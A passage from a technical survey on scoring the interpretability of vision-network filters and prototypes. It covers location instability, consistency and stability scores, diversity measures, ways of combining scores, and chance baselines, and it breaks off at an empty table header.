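| ProtoQuant | 2,048 | 82.1 | 0.514 | 18.1 |
| DisParQ | 1,024 | 81.5 | 0.385 | 36.4 |
| PatchSAE | 49,152 | 76.2 | 0.455 | 24.7 |
| TopK SAE | 2,048 | 68.8 | 0.462 | 20.6 |
| PIP-Net | 768 | 68.5 | 0.376 | 30.5 |
| MSAE | 8,192 | 59.0 | 0.460 | 18.0 |
| CFM | 8,192 | 54.7 | 0.378 | 22.9 |

ProtoQuant has the best foreground purity but the worst impurity, while CFM has the worst foreground purity and almost the best impurity. The two scores therefore rank these models in opposite order on how well their concepts keep to one part. This may be because a score that counts pixels depends mostly on a model's large, common concepts, while a score that averages over concepts gives the same weight to small, rare ones.

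ProtoQuant's low locality fits the idea that it splits parts among several concepts. Its purity is slightly higher than DisParQ's, but its best concept for each part overlaps the part only half as well as DisParQ's does. The number of concepts can't explain the whole pattern, since MSAE has four times as many as ProtoQuant and a much lower purity. A more direct check would count how many concepts share each part's name and test whether ProtoQuant still leads in purity when every model may use only one concept per part.

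## Stability, or whether a filter finds the same part in every image

A filter can respond in one compact spot in every photograph and still mark the head of one bird and the tail of the next. To test for this, researchers check whether the filter marks the same part on different birds. They also use the word "stability" for a separate test, in which they disturb a single photograph, for example by adding noise, and check whether the marked part changes. A filter can pass either test and fail the other. It might mark the beaks of robins and the feet of ducks, and still mark those parts when noise is added. Or it might mark the head in every clean photograph but not in a noisy one.

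### Location instability step by step

Zhang and colleagues compare photographs of different animals with a score called location instability. They reason that if a filter always represents the shoulder, its distance from the head should change little from one animal to the next. They calculate the score as follows:

1. Find the cell where the filter's activation peaks, and take the centre of that cell's receptive field as the filter's position in the image.
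2. Measure the distance from this position to a landmark, such as the centre of the head, and divide it by the length of the image's diagonal.
3. Do this for the 100 images with the strongest peaks among those that contain the landmark.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 100 distances.
5. Average the result over the landmarks, and then over all the filters in the layer.

Suppose the distances in three images are 0.18, 0.20 and 0.22. The mean is 0.20, so the squared differences from the mean are 0.0004, 0 and 0.0004. Their average is 0.00027, and the square root of that is 0.016. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has a diagonal of 317 pixels, so the filter's distance from the landmark typically varies by about 5 pixels. Distances of 0.58, 0.60 and 0.62 would give the same score, because the score measures only how much the distances vary.

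Even a perfect filter would score slightly above 0, because its position is rounded to the nearest point on the feature map's grid. On a 14 by 14 map, these points are 16 pixels apart, and the rounding adds a standard deviation of about 0.015. The published averages are all several times higher, so rounding explains little of them.

According to Zhang and colleagues, the score has two advantages over IoU: it doesn't require estimating the receptive field's size, and it can be used for parts without names.

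### When the distance is misleading

A filter can follow a part perfectly and still get a poor score, because the part moves relative to the landmark. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake, where the distance between the head and tail changes as it bends. Suppose a filter always marks the tip of the tail, and the tip's distance from the head is 0.10 when the snake is coiled, 0.45 when it is half stretched and 0.80 when it is straight. The filter's location instability relative to the head is 0.29, about twice the average for an ordinary VGG-16 on other animals.

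Animals with less flexible bodies may show a milder version of this problem. Among the 30 kinds of animal in the ILSVRC photographs, lizards had the highest instability in all four ordinary networks, and turtles had the highest in all four interpretable ones. This may be because lizards bend and turtles pull in their heads, but their photographs could also be harder for other reasons.

Changes in scale have a similar effect. If a bird's tail is 100, 150 and 200 pixels from its head in three photographs, a perfect tail filter has an instability of 0.13 relative to the head. A perfect filter for the shoulder, which is a quarter of the way along the same line, scores 0.03. Filters for parts near the landmarks therefore look more stable than filters for parts far from them. Zhang and colleagues cropped the photographs around the animals, which removes much of the variation in scale but not in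 pose, so a bird that faces the camera still has its head and tail close together in the image.

This may have helped the interpretable CNN on PASCAL-Part, where the landmarks were the head, neck and torso. Zhang and colleagues observed that its filters usually represented heads, which are close to two of these landmarks and not far from the third.

The opposite error occurs when a filter marks two places equally far from a landmark. Suppose a bird's head and tail are each 60 pixels from its back, on opposite sides, and a filter marks the head in half the photographs and the tail in the other half.

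| Landmark | Distance when the filter marks the head | Distance when it marks the tail | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back | 60 pixels | 60 pixels | 0 |
| Head | 0 pixels | 120 pixels | 0.19 |
| Tail | 120 pixels | 0 pixels | 0.19 |

If the back were the only landmark, the filter would seem perfectly stable. Including the head and the tail reveals the error and raises the average to 0.13, which is still slightly better than the average filter in an ordinary VGG-16.

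Adding landmarks doesn't always solve the problem. If the head, back and tail lie on a straight line, each landmark is equally far from any two spots that mirror each other across that line. A filter that alternated between a flying bird's wingtips could then score 0. With only two landmarks, as in the ILSVRC tests, every position off the line through them has such a mirror image.

The standard deviation also doesn't show how often a filter misses its usual place. A filter that keeps exactly the same distance from the head in 95 photographs, but is off by half the diagonal in the other five, has an instability of 0.11. A filter whose distance is too long by 0.11 of the diagonal in half the photographs and too short by the same amount in the rest gets the same score, although it never marks the usual place. Reporting the share of photographs in which the distance is close to its usual value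 would distinguish these filters.

Finally, the 100 images that activate a filter most strongly are not a random sample. They may show similar birds in similar poses, which would lower the instability. The score also doesn't penalize a filter for shifting to other parts of the bird when its activation is weaker. CUB has about 11,800 photographs, so the score reveals little about how the filter behaves in most of them.

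### How much the interpretable CNN's loss contributes

Zhang and colleagues found lower location instability in interpretable networks than in ordinary ones in almost every comparison. Their results also show how much the choice of comparison matters. The table gives average scores for filters in the top convolutional layer of VGG-16 networks trained to recognise a single kind of animal.

| Network | CUB | PASCAL-Part | ILSVRC |
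|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VGG-16 | 0.137 | 0.139 | 0.144 |
| Ordinary VGG-16 with an extra layer | 0.097 | 0.125 | 0.121 |
| Interpretable VGG-16 without the loss | – | 0.094 | – |
| Interpretable VGG-16 | 0.076 | 0.096 | 0.085 |

On CUB, instability fell from 0.137 to 0.076, or from about 43 pixels to 24 in a photograph 224 pixels wide. But the interpretable network also has an extra convolutional layer. Adding an ordinary layer to VGG-16 lowered instability to 0.097, so about two thirds of the improvement could come from the extra layer alone. The main tables in the paper's first version, from 2017, compared the interpretable network only with the original VGG-16, and the supplement covered other modified networks. The 2019 version includes the fairer comparison in its main tables.

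On PASCAL-Part, the loss made almost no difference. VGG-16 scored 0.094 with the mask layers alone and 0.096 with the loss added, which is slightly worse. In the other three kinds of network, the loss lowered the average by at most 0.002.

A separate comparison does support the loss. For this one, Zhang and colleagues measured filters in the first of the two interpretable layers, not the top one.

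| Filters in the first of the two layers | PASCAL-Part | ILSVRC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network with an extra layer | 0.139 | 0.142 |
| With the mask but without the loss | 0.134 | 0.136 |
| With the mask and the loss | 0.126 | 0.118 |

The loss lowered instability for all 30 animals in ILSVRC and for five of the six in PASCAL-Part, all but cats. The loss accounts for about three quarters of the total improvement on ILSVRC and three fifths on PASCAL-Part.

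The two comparisons probably differ because the mask affects the next layer. A mask can't move a peak in its own layer, because the template is highest where the peak is, but it removes activations far from the peak before the map reaches the layer above. Filters in the top layer therefore receive only a compact patch of activation from each filter below, which limits where they can peak, with or without the loss. If this is right, the top layer's low instability is mostly an effect of the mask, and the first layer is the better test of the loss.

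When a network recognises several animals, measuring stability also requires choosing which animal's landmarks to use for each filter. For each interpretable filter, Zhang and colleagues used the animal that activated it most, and for each ordinary filter, the animal that gave the lowest instability. Choosing the lowest value favours the ordinary filters, but on PASCAL-Part the interpretable VGG-16 still had an instability of 0.075, compared with 0.142 for the original VGG-16 and 0.099 for the version with an extra ordinary layer.

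All of these figures should be compared with a chance level. If a filter's peak fell at a random place in a square image, its instability would be 0.10 relative to a landmark fixed at the centre and 0.20 relative to one fixed in a corner. The ordinary VGG-16's scores lie within this range, so its filters may be little more stable than random peaks. A filter that always peaked at the centre would also score 0.10 if the landmark were equally likely to be anywhere in the image. In cropped photographs, the landmark's position varies less, so such a filter would probably score even lower. An average of 0.096 on PASCAL-Part is therefore weak evidence that filters follow parts. Scoring a fixed central position on the same photographs would give a proper baseline.

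### Consistency scores for prototypes

Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, checked which landmarks were near the peak instead of measuring distances. They designed their scores for prototypes, which usually belong to one class, such as a species of bird, but the same method would work for a filter's peak.

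For each photograph, they compare the prototype with every position in the network's feature map, enlarge the resulting map to the size of the image and find its highest point. They then centre a 72-by-72-pixel box on that point and list which of CUB's 15 landmarks it contains. A prototype is consistent if the same landmark is in the box in at least 80% of the test photographs of its species. The network's consistency score is the share of its prototypes that are consistent.

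If a species has 30 test photographs, the same landmark must be in the box in at least 24 of them. Unlike location instability, the score uses every test photograph of the species, so it includes failures outside the top 100. But it also counts photographs in which the part is hidden as failures. If a bird's legs are hidden in a quarter of the photographs, a perfect leg prototype reaches only 75%, below the 80% needed to pass.

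The cut-off also makes the result for a single prototype depend partly on chance. With 30 photographs, a prototype that finds its landmark 75% of the time in the long run would still pass about 35% of the time, and one that finds it 85% of the time would fail about 15% of the time. Averaging over many prototypes partly cancels out these errors.

The size of the box also affects whether a prototype counts as consistent. Suppose a prototype's peak is on a bird's eye in half of the photographs and on its breast, 60 pixels directly below, in the other half. If the throat is halfway between them, it is 30 pixels from each peak. A box that reaches 36 pixels in each direction includes the throat every time, so the prototype counts as perfectly consistent. A box 48 pixels wide would never include the throat, and the prototype could fail.

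A fixed-size box also makes the test easier to pass for small birds than for large ones. If a bird is 36 pixels across, a box centred anywhere on it contains all of its visible landmarks, so any prototype that responds to the bird passes. In a close-up, the same box may cover only part of the head. Scaling the box to the size of the bird would reduce this difference. Tests by Carmichael and colleagues showed that the method for projecting the peak onto the image also matters.

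#### Using the scores with part masks

Huang and colleagues also tested their network on PartImageNet, which has masks instead of points. With masks, it is less clear when a part is "inside" a box. If any overlap counted, a box almost anywhere on a bird would contain some of its body, and nearly every prototype would be consistent. If the whole part had to fit, no prototype could match a body wider than 72 pixels. A reasonable compromise would be to count only the part that covers the peak, or the one that covers most of the box.

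The stability measure needs a further change for networks that label every pixel of an image. Huang and colleagues complain that researchers applied the ProtoPNet design to image segmentation and other fields and judged the results only by looking at examples. A prototype in a segmentation network may mark a large region or several separate ones, and a box around a single peak would miss most of the marked area. The natural extension would be to assign a part to the prototype's whole region in each image, then count how often that part is the same across images.

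### Adding noise to a photograph

Perturbation stability, as Huang and colleagues define it, measures whether a prototype's box contains the same landmarks after a little random noise is added to the photograph. The score is the share of test photographs in which the landmarks are exactly the same before and after, averaged over the prototypes.

The noise for every network follows the same bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is a fifth of the full range, enough to make a photograph visibly grainy. Huang and colleagues also tried adversarial noise, which an algorithm designs to change the prototype's activation map. They say the results agreed with those for random noise.

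Requiring identical lists is strict. On a 7 by 7 feature map, a shift of one cell moves the box by 32 pixels, almost half its width. A prototype that stays on the head could lose the forehead from its list and count as unstable. A small shift is most likely to change the list around the head, where seven of the 15 landmarks are close together. A prototype on the wing can move just as far without changing its list, because fewer landmarks are nearby.

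A prototype that responds to the sky may have no landmarks in its box. Its list is then empty before and after the noise, so it gets a perfect stability score even if the peak has moved from one corner of the photograph to another. The consistency score penalizes such a prototype, because its box never contains a landmark.

Neither score shows whether a prototype finds the part it is said to find. If a researcher describes a prototype as a beak detector, but its box contains only the feet in every photograph, with or without noise, the prototype still scores 100% on both consistency and stability. Both scores measure whether the box contains the same part each time, regardless of the description. To check the description, the researcher has to look at which landmark is in the box. Huang and colleagues' method produces this information, but neither score includes it.

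The table shows results on CUB for networks built on ResNet-34, all in percent.

| Network | Consistency | Stability | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 70.1 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 79.2 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 80.3 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 81.1 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 82.8 |
| Huang and colleagues, revised ProtoPNet | 52.9 | 66.3 | 82.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, complete network | 70.6 | 72.1 | 84.0 |

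Only about one in seven ProtoPNet prototypes was consistent, although the design is based on the idea that each prototype represents a part. Noise changed the list of landmarks in nearly half of the cases. The two percentages can't be compared directly because the scores are calculated differently. A prototype that finds its landmark in 79% of photographs adds nothing to the consistency score, while one whose list stays the same under noise in 79% of photographs adds 0.79 to the sum used to calculate the stability score.

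The complete network has two additions designed to improve these scores. One makes the deep feature map preserve more of an early layer's spatial layout, and the other stops prototypes from affecting the scores of other species. But simpler changes to ProtoPNet, including a different similarity measure and a loss that makes a species' prototypes differ from one another, had already raised consistency from 15.1% to 52.9%, about two thirds of the total gain.

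Huang and colleagues conclude that more accurate networks generally have more consistent and stable prototypes. This is true of the networks in the table, but their other results show that high accuracy doesn't require consistency. Five ProtoTrees combined were 87.2% accurate with a consistency of only 16.8%, while a single copy of Huang and colleagues' network was 87.1% accurate with a consistency of 56.9%. Combining networks can correct their mistakes without making any prototype more consistent.

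Researchers still use both scores. *OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that gives each class five fixed prototypes and makes all the prototypes compete at every position in the image. Each prototype's contribution then comes from the single position where it does best. On CUB, OPAL had the second-best consistency and stability among the prototype networks compared. CUB was the only one of the paper's five datasets with annotated parts, so for cats, dogs, cars and flowers the evidence is example images, such as those in which one prototype repeatedly marks the ears of Abyssinian cats.

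Carretero and colleagues say the competition directs each prototype to the same concept in different images. This is plausible, but the effect would be indirect, because the competition takes place within one image and discourages two prototypes from occupying the same spot. It does not compare a prototype's position in one image with its position in the next, so any consistency must come from what the network learns during training.

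### Changing the rest of the image

Noise affects the whole photograph, including the part that a prototype is supposed to represent. A more targeted test changes only areas that should be irrelevant, such as the background. If a head prototype moves when someone alters the branches behind the bird, it did not depend on the head alone. The test only makes sense for prototypes or filters that represent parts of the object, because a filter for the sky should respond differently when the sky changes.

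Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) used a benchmark of this kind in *ProtoQuant* to test their own network and several others. Location change reflects how much the marked place shifts when the image is modified, and activation change reflects how much the response strength changes. Lower is better in every column. The networks in the last three rows use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch influence every other.

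| Network | Location change | Activation change | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.00 | 23.70 | 8.20 |
| TesNet | 16.00 | 3.40 | 5.80 |
| ProtoPool | 31.80 | 11.20 | 4.80 |
| ProtoQuant, CNN | 11.72 | 6.80 | 1.73 |
| InfoDisent, transformer | 0.37 | 0.11 | 16.45 |
| ProtoViT, transformer | 21.68 | 2.92 | 2.60 |
| ProtoQuant, transformer | 20.30 | 0.07 | 0.35 |

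The table leaves out ProtoTree because its published figures match ProtoPNet's in every column except location change, and the match looks like a copying error. The networks have different backbones (the underlying networks that supply their features), so ProtoQuant's advantage among the CNNs may partly come from its newer backbone.

The transformer version of ProtoQuant shows almost no activation change but a large location change. Janusz and colleagues attribute this to the inaccuracy of current methods for visualising where a prototype is active. Near-ties could also produce this result. If a prototype's activation is 0.991 on one patch and 0.990 on another far away, a tiny disturbance can reverse their order, which moves the peak a long way but barely changes its activation. ProtoQuant may be especially prone to this because it sharpens the match between each patch and its closest concept,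 which can leave several patches with activations near 1. Counting a move only when the new location had a clearly lower activation than the old one before the disturbance would separate near-ties from real shifts.

InfoDisent has the opposite problem. Its prototypes hardly moved, yet its accuracy fell from 83.66% to 67.21%. So a prototype can stay in the same place in the image even when the network's classification changes.

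## Diversity, and how the scores are combined

A layer of 512 filters that all detect heads perfectly would score well on overlap, purity and stability, but it wouldn't show whether the network also relies on wings or legs. Averaging the filters' scores can't reveal that the other parts are missing, so diversity needs a separate score for the layer as a whole.

The interpretable CNN comes close to this case because its filters usually represented heads. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the head is the most distinctive part of most animals, so a network trained only to classify can do so without using the other parts.

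There are two main measures of diversity. One counts the different concepts that a layer's filters match, and the other measures how much of each image the filters together cover.

### Counting distinct concepts

Bau and colleagues score a layer by counting the different labels that Network Dissection gives the layer's filters at the 0.04 cut-off. They call this the number of unique detectors, and they also report the total number of filters with a label. Both numbers are needed, as these invented layers of 512 filters show.

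| What the filters match | Filters with a label | Distinct concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All match the head | 512 | 1 |
| Four match one part each, 508 match nothing | 4 | 4 |
| 128 match each of four parts | 512 | 4 |

The last two layers have the same number of distinct concepts, although nearly all the filters in one of them match nothing.

A single filter is enough to add a concept to the count, but each filter counts only towards the label it matches best. If every filter that responds to beaks matches "head" slightly better, "beak" is not counted. Broden also has only one "leg" label for all animals, so a filter for cats' legs and a filter for horses' legs count as one concept. Because the total includes colours, textures and scenes, it can be high in a layer with few part filters. Bau and colleagues found many texture detectors but few object detectors in networks trained without human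 labels.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether a wider layer represents more concepts. They tripled the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 filters to 768 and replaced the layers after it with a simpler averaging step. Many more distinct concepts appeared, though the averaging step may account for some of the increase. Widening the layer to 1,024 or 2,048 filters added few new ones. They suggest that AlexNet can't separate more concepts, or that recognising scenes doesn't require more. Broden's limited vocabulary can't be the whole explanation, because deeper networks matched more concepts in the same dataset.

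A network with a higher count isn't necessarily more accurate. When Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers, the count fell considerably while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%.

### Counting explained pixels

Shen and colleagues measure diversity without concept labels. A pixel counts as explained if the masks of at least 20% of the layer's filters cover it. Diversity is the share of an image's pixels that are explained, averaged over the test images.

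The next table applies this formula to the 10,000-pixel bird photograph and an invented layer of 600 filters. Its values are not published results.

| What the filters mark | Filters covering each marked pixel | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| All mark the whole photograph | 100% | 1 |
| All mark the head | 100% | 0.08 |
| Five equal groups mark separate regions that fill the photograph | 20% | 1 |
| Six equal groups mark separate regions that fill the photograph | 16.7% | 0 |

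Filters that fire everywhere get the highest possible score, even though they don't distinguish any part of the image from another. Dividing the photograph among six groups instead of five lowers the score from 1 to 0, although the layer separates more regions. The score therefore measures how much of the image lies where many filters fire at once, not how many parts the filters represent.

Small differences in group size can matter too. In the last layer of VGG-16, a pixel counts as explained only if at least 103 of the 512 filters mark it. Five groups of nearly equal size would have 102 or 103 filters each, so if their masks didn't overlap, only the regions of the two larger groups would count. Real groups vary more in size and their masks overlap, so such an exact cut-off is unlikely. But a similar problem could affect the interpretable CNN for birds, in which Zhang and colleagues assigned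 36.5% of the filters to the torso, 21.2% to the neck and 19.2% to the head. If each filter marked exactly the region it was named after, the torso and neck would count as explained but the head would not.

The problem could be worse for networks that recognise several animals. Shen and colleagues divide the filters of these networks into 16 groups and train each group to respond to very few kinds of animal. Suppose the groups are equal in size, each responds to only one of six animals, and they are spread as evenly as possible. Each animal would then have two or three groups, or at most 19% of the filters. Diversity would be 0 in every photograph, even if the active filters covered the whole image. The specialisation that this training encourages can therefore lower the diversity score.

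The score also treats the background like any other region. The bird fills 40% of the example photograph, so a layer whose filters covered every part of the bird perfectly and none of the background would have a diversity of at most 0.40. A higher score requires filters that respond to the branches or the sky.

### Comparing networks at equal diversity

Lowering the activation threshold, τ, enlarges each filter's mask or leaves it unchanged, so diversity cannot fall. Inconsistency usually rises, because larger masks extend onto other parts. If researchers compared two networks at a single threshold, one might look purer only because its masks were smaller.

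This is why Shen and colleagues vary the threshold τ. Each value gives one point on a curve of inconsistency against diversity. They then compare the networks at the same diversity, where lower inconsistency is better.

The curves for two networks can cross. Suppose one network has an inconsistency of 0.30 at a diversity of 0.1 and 1.10 at a diversity of 0.7, while another has 0.60 and 0.85 at the same diversities. The first is purer when the masks cover little of the image, and the second when they cover most of it. Neither is better overall, which a single pair of numbers would not show.

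Two sets of filters can have the same diversity but different mask sizes. A diversity of 1 requires every pixel to be in the masks of at least 20% of the filters, so the average mask must fill at least 20% of the image. Five equal groups of filters can reach this minimum if each group marks a different fifth of the image, which is 2,000 pixels in the bird photograph. Three groups could mark only background, one the torso, and the fifth the rest of the bird, giving an average inconsistency of 0.26. If all the filters marked the same places, each mask would have to fill the whole photograph to reach the same diversity, and the inconsistency would be 1.11.

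The first layer is purer, so it should score better. But the 20% cut-off especially favours a network with about five groups, the number Shen and colleagues used for single animals. Ten equal groups with separate masks would have a diversity of 0 unless the cut-off were lowered to 10%. Repeating the comparison with several cut-offs would show how much the result depends on this choice.

### What the curves showed

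Shen and colleagues trained compositional versions of VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161. Across these networks, they used PASCAL-Part, CUB, and the face datasets CelebA and Helen. Measuring inconsistency requires masks of the concepts, which they describe for PASCAL-Part and Helen. They left out photographs in which much of the animal was missing.

The baseline shuffles an ordinary network's feature maps between images, so that a response to one bird lies over a photograph of another. Shuffling breaks the link between a filter's response and the image's content but keeps the response's typical size, shape and position, which makes this baseline stricter than random pixels. A filter that always fires at the centre of the photograph would score about the same before and after shuffling, even if most heads are there.

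The inconsistency of ordinary networks was close to this baseline. At the same diversity, compositional CNNs had lower inconsistency than both ordinary networks and interpretable CNNs. They also reached higher diversity than the interpretable CNNs, some of which couldn't reach high values at any threshold.

Ordinary networks may still have some part filters, because the curves average over all of a layer's filters and can hide a minority of good ones. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues asked people to judge filters, about 7% corresponded to a part. If 7% of filters had an inconsistency of 0 and the rest scored 1.11, the same as random masks in the bird photograph, the average would be 1.03, which would look much like the baseline on a plotted curve. Network Dissection would still count the concepts that those few filters matched.

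Accuracy fell somewhat as purity improved. For single animals in PASCAL-Part, the compositional VGG-16 was 97.1% accurate, between the interpretable and ordinary versions. At distinguishing six animals, it was the least accurate of the three, at 87.5%.

### Why the interpretable CNN does well on one score and badly on another

The interpretable CNN had much higher part interpretability than ordinary networks but did poorly on Shen and colleagues' curves. These results are compatible because part interpretability is an average over filters. A layer full of head filters can score 1, even though its diversity in the example photograph is only 0.08.

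Shen and colleagues attribute the low diversity to the small regions that the filters mark. The mask layer helps keep these regions small. It preserves only the diamond around each filter's peak, which covers at most 13% of a 14 by 14 map, and a low threshold can't bring back the activations it removes. Since a pixel counts as explained only if at least 20% of the filters mark it, diversity can't exceed 0.13/0.20, or about 0.64, even with the best possible arrangement of diamonds. This calculation assumes that Shen and colleagues used the maps from after the mask layer, as Zhang and colleagues do. It also counts whole cells, and projecting each cell onto a wider region of the image would raise the limit.

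Whether this is a fault depends on what the network is for. Zhang and colleagues wanted each filter to represent one part of an animal, so their filters did not need to cover the sky. A fairer test would count only the pixels on the animal. If the filters still covered mostly the head, the layer would lack diversity even for that goal.

The published comparison also doesn't use exactly the same networks. VGG-16 is the only architecture that both groups used to test the interpretable design, and Shen and colleagues added batch normalisation to theirs. They also applied the design to ResNet-18, a residual network, a type that Zhang and colleagues had deliberately left out. Poor results on ResNet-18 are therefore weak evidence about the design as Zhang and colleagues intended it.

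### Work that reports several scores

No published index appears to combine purity, stability and diversity in one number. Shen and colleagues come closest with curves that relate purity to diversity but leave out stability.

Such an index might come from later work that also trains groups of filters to represent different concepts. In *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Networks*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to networks that create images. A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which produces images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell them from real ones. In the interpretable version, each filter in one layer of the generator is meant to always produce the same part of a face, such as the mouth. The researchers divided 512 filters into 24 groups and found that the filters represented 11 concepts, so the number of groups is not a reliable count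 of concepts.

To test whether the filters control the right parts, the researchers swapped the feature maps of one group between two generated faces. Ten volunteers saw each altered face and chose, from four images, the one that had supplied the new part, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The researchers also divided the average change per pixel outside the part by the average change per pixel inside it. A lower ratio means a more local edit. The table gives the results for mouths.

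| Method | Correct choices (%) | Change outside ÷ change inside |
|---|---|---|
| Editing in Style | 37.9 | 1.365 |
| Feature Collaging | 56.0 | 0.187 |
| Interpretable StyleGAN | 83.6 | 0.061 |
| Interpretable BigGAN | 89.6 | 0.030 |

The ratio is the closest measure here to a purity score, but it makes edits to small parts look more local than they are. If a mouth fills 2% of the image, the rest of the image has 49 times as many pixels, so a ratio of 0.030 means that the total change outside the mouth is 0.030 × 49, or about 1.5 times the total change inside it.

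Two further tests checked whether a swapped face kept its identity and whether the generated images looked realistic. Realism fell in both GANs. On a standard measure where lower is better, StyleGAN's score rose from 12.86 to 18.81 and BigGAN's from 41.81 to 56.74. Li and colleagues report all four tests separately, without combining any results, and use only examples to show that filters represent the same concept across images.

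Papers on prototypes and learned concepts also report their scores separately. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) provides 22 measures, 13 of them new, and applies them to ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the consistency and stability scores for prototypes to the exact part masks in FunnyBirds. It reports them alongside other measures, such as how many prototypes an explanation needs.

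Carretero and colleagues write that OPAL is well balanced when consistency and stability are "considered jointly", but they give two numbers, 50.5 and 75.9, which are not on a common scale.

Wittenmayer and colleagues had to weigh conflicting scores when they chose the size of CFM's concept set. Larger sets made image classification more accurate but lowered a consistency score that doesn't use human labels. They settled on 8,192 concepts, which gave the best average result for labelling image regions and reasonable results on the other two measures. They based this choice on the model's intended uses, and readers can disagree with it because the scores are reported separately.

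### How the method of combining changes the ranking

Researchers who want to combine the scores into a single number first have to put them on a common scale, and the result depends on how they do this. For example, filter A in the bird photograph has an inconsistency of 0.898. Its purity would be 1 − 0.898/1.61 = 0.44 if they divided by the maximum inconsistency for five concepts, or 1 − 0.898/1.11 = 0.19 if they divided by the inconsistency of a random mask.

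The next choice is how to combine the scores. Suppose two networks have the following scores, each from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Network 1 has reliable filters that nearly all represent the head, while Network 2 has less reliable filters for more parts.

| | Network 1 | Network 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Stability | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Diversity | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Average of the three | 0.67 | 0.60 |
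| Lowest of the three | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Network 1 ranks higher when the scores are averaged, but Network 2 ranks higher when each network is judged by its lowest score. When the scores are listed separately, neither network is better overall, because Network 1 leads on purity and stability and Network 2 leads on diversity.

An average lets high purity and stability make up for a lack of diversity. The ranking it produces also depends on how the scores are scaled. If researchers divided each score by the higher of the two networks' values, a common way to make scores comparable, both averages would be 0.78 and the networks would tie. Adding a third network with a diversity of 1 would break the tie in favour of Network 1, although neither of the original networks had changed.

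The minimum prevents a high score from making up for a low one, but it rises only when the weakest score improves. If Network 1's purity rose from 0.50 to 0.90, its minimum would stay at 0.20.

Which network is better depends on the purpose. Someone who only wants to check whether a classifier looks at a bird's head would prefer Network 1, while someone who wants to know which parts contributed to each decision would probably prefer Network 2, if its filters are reliable enough to interpret. Listing the scores separately lets both readers choose the network that suits their purpose.

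Even a complete list of averages doesn't show whether the same filters do well on every score. If 300 of a layer's 500 filters are pure and 300 are stable, anywhere from 100 to 300 could be both. A more useful combined measure might count the distinct parts represented by filters that pass both a purity test and a stability test. The 512 perfect head filters would score 1, and a layer with a reliable filter for each of the four parts would score 4. The score would still depend on the cut-offs and on the annotators' list of parts, but someone could check it by looking at the filters.

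## Checks against chance, human judgement and the network's behaviour

Any of these scores can be calculated for filters that have learned nothing, so a good score is evidence that a filter represents a part only if random filters would score worse. Researchers have tested this by scrambling the filters, and have tested the formulas by scrambling the labels. They have also compared the scores with people's judgements and measured how a network's output changes when they remove a filter.

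### Scrambling the filters

Network Dissection's masks cover about 0.5% of the pixels. If they were placed at random, their overlap with a concept that covers 8% of the pixels would be about 0.04% of all pixels, giving a pooled IoU of 0.04/8.46, or about 0.005. No concept of any size would score higher than 0.005 with randomly placed masks, and the cut-off is eight times as high. Random placement therefore can't explain the published counts of detectors.

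Even a filter with random weights responds to some edges and colours more than others, so it doesn't fire in random places. This is presumably why La Rosa and colleagues found generic colour descriptions in untrained networks. Part filters, however, seem to need training. When Zhou and colleagues followed an AlexNet as it learned to recognise scenes, object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each.

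A stricter test keeps everything the network has learned but mixes the filters together. It addresses the finding in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that the images that most strongly activate random mixtures of units are as coherent as those for single units. If single filters have no special role in representing concepts, mixtures of them should match just as many concepts.

Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 filters in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. At each position in an image, the filters' 256 activations can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 256-dimensional space. The researchers rotated this space at random, making each new "filter" a weighted sum of all the old ones. The squares of its weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16. If an old filter has an activation of 10 on a bird's head, it typically adds or subtracts only about 0.6 from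 each new filter's activation.

Rotating the activations loses no information, because the reverse rotation restores them exactly. A network that included the reverse rotation would classify every image as before. The researchers also checked that a network could learn to use the rotated activations. They froze the lower layers of a scene classifier with 50.3% accuracy and retrained the top layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% without the rotation and 51.7% with it.

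However, the number of distinct concepts that the filters matched fell by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced the number less. Ten further random rotations of two AlexNets, one trained on scenes and one on objects, lowered the number in both. The drop was larger in the scene network, which had matched more concepts before rotation.

The count therefore measures something about the individual filters, not just how much information the layer contains. The remaining fifth can serve as a chance level. If a layer matched 50 concepts, random mixtures of its filters would match about 10. The test also shows why top images are misleading. For heads, the images that most activated the best mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture's IoU over the whole dataset was lower than the best single filter's.

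Rotation may also explain why batch normalisation lowered the count of concepts while accuracy rose slightly. Zhou and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation evens out the scale of the activations, which lets the network drift during training towards rotated versions of its filters that work equally well for classification. They offer this as an intuition and did not test it. The rotation results combine all kinds of concepts, so the fall for parts alone could be larger or smaller than 80%.

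### Scrambling the labels

A scoring formula can also be flawed. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* tests 18 formulas by damaging the labels and checking whether the score gets worse. The missing labels test removes a random half of a concept's labels, which imitates a description that is too specific, such as "black cat" for a neuron that responds to all cats. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding random ones, which imitates a description that is too general, such as "animal" for a neuron that responds only to dogs.

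These changes would have the following effects on a filter that marks exactly the 800 head pixels in the 10,000-pixel bird photograph. Accuracy is the share of all pixels where the mask matches the labels.

| Pixels labelled as head | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
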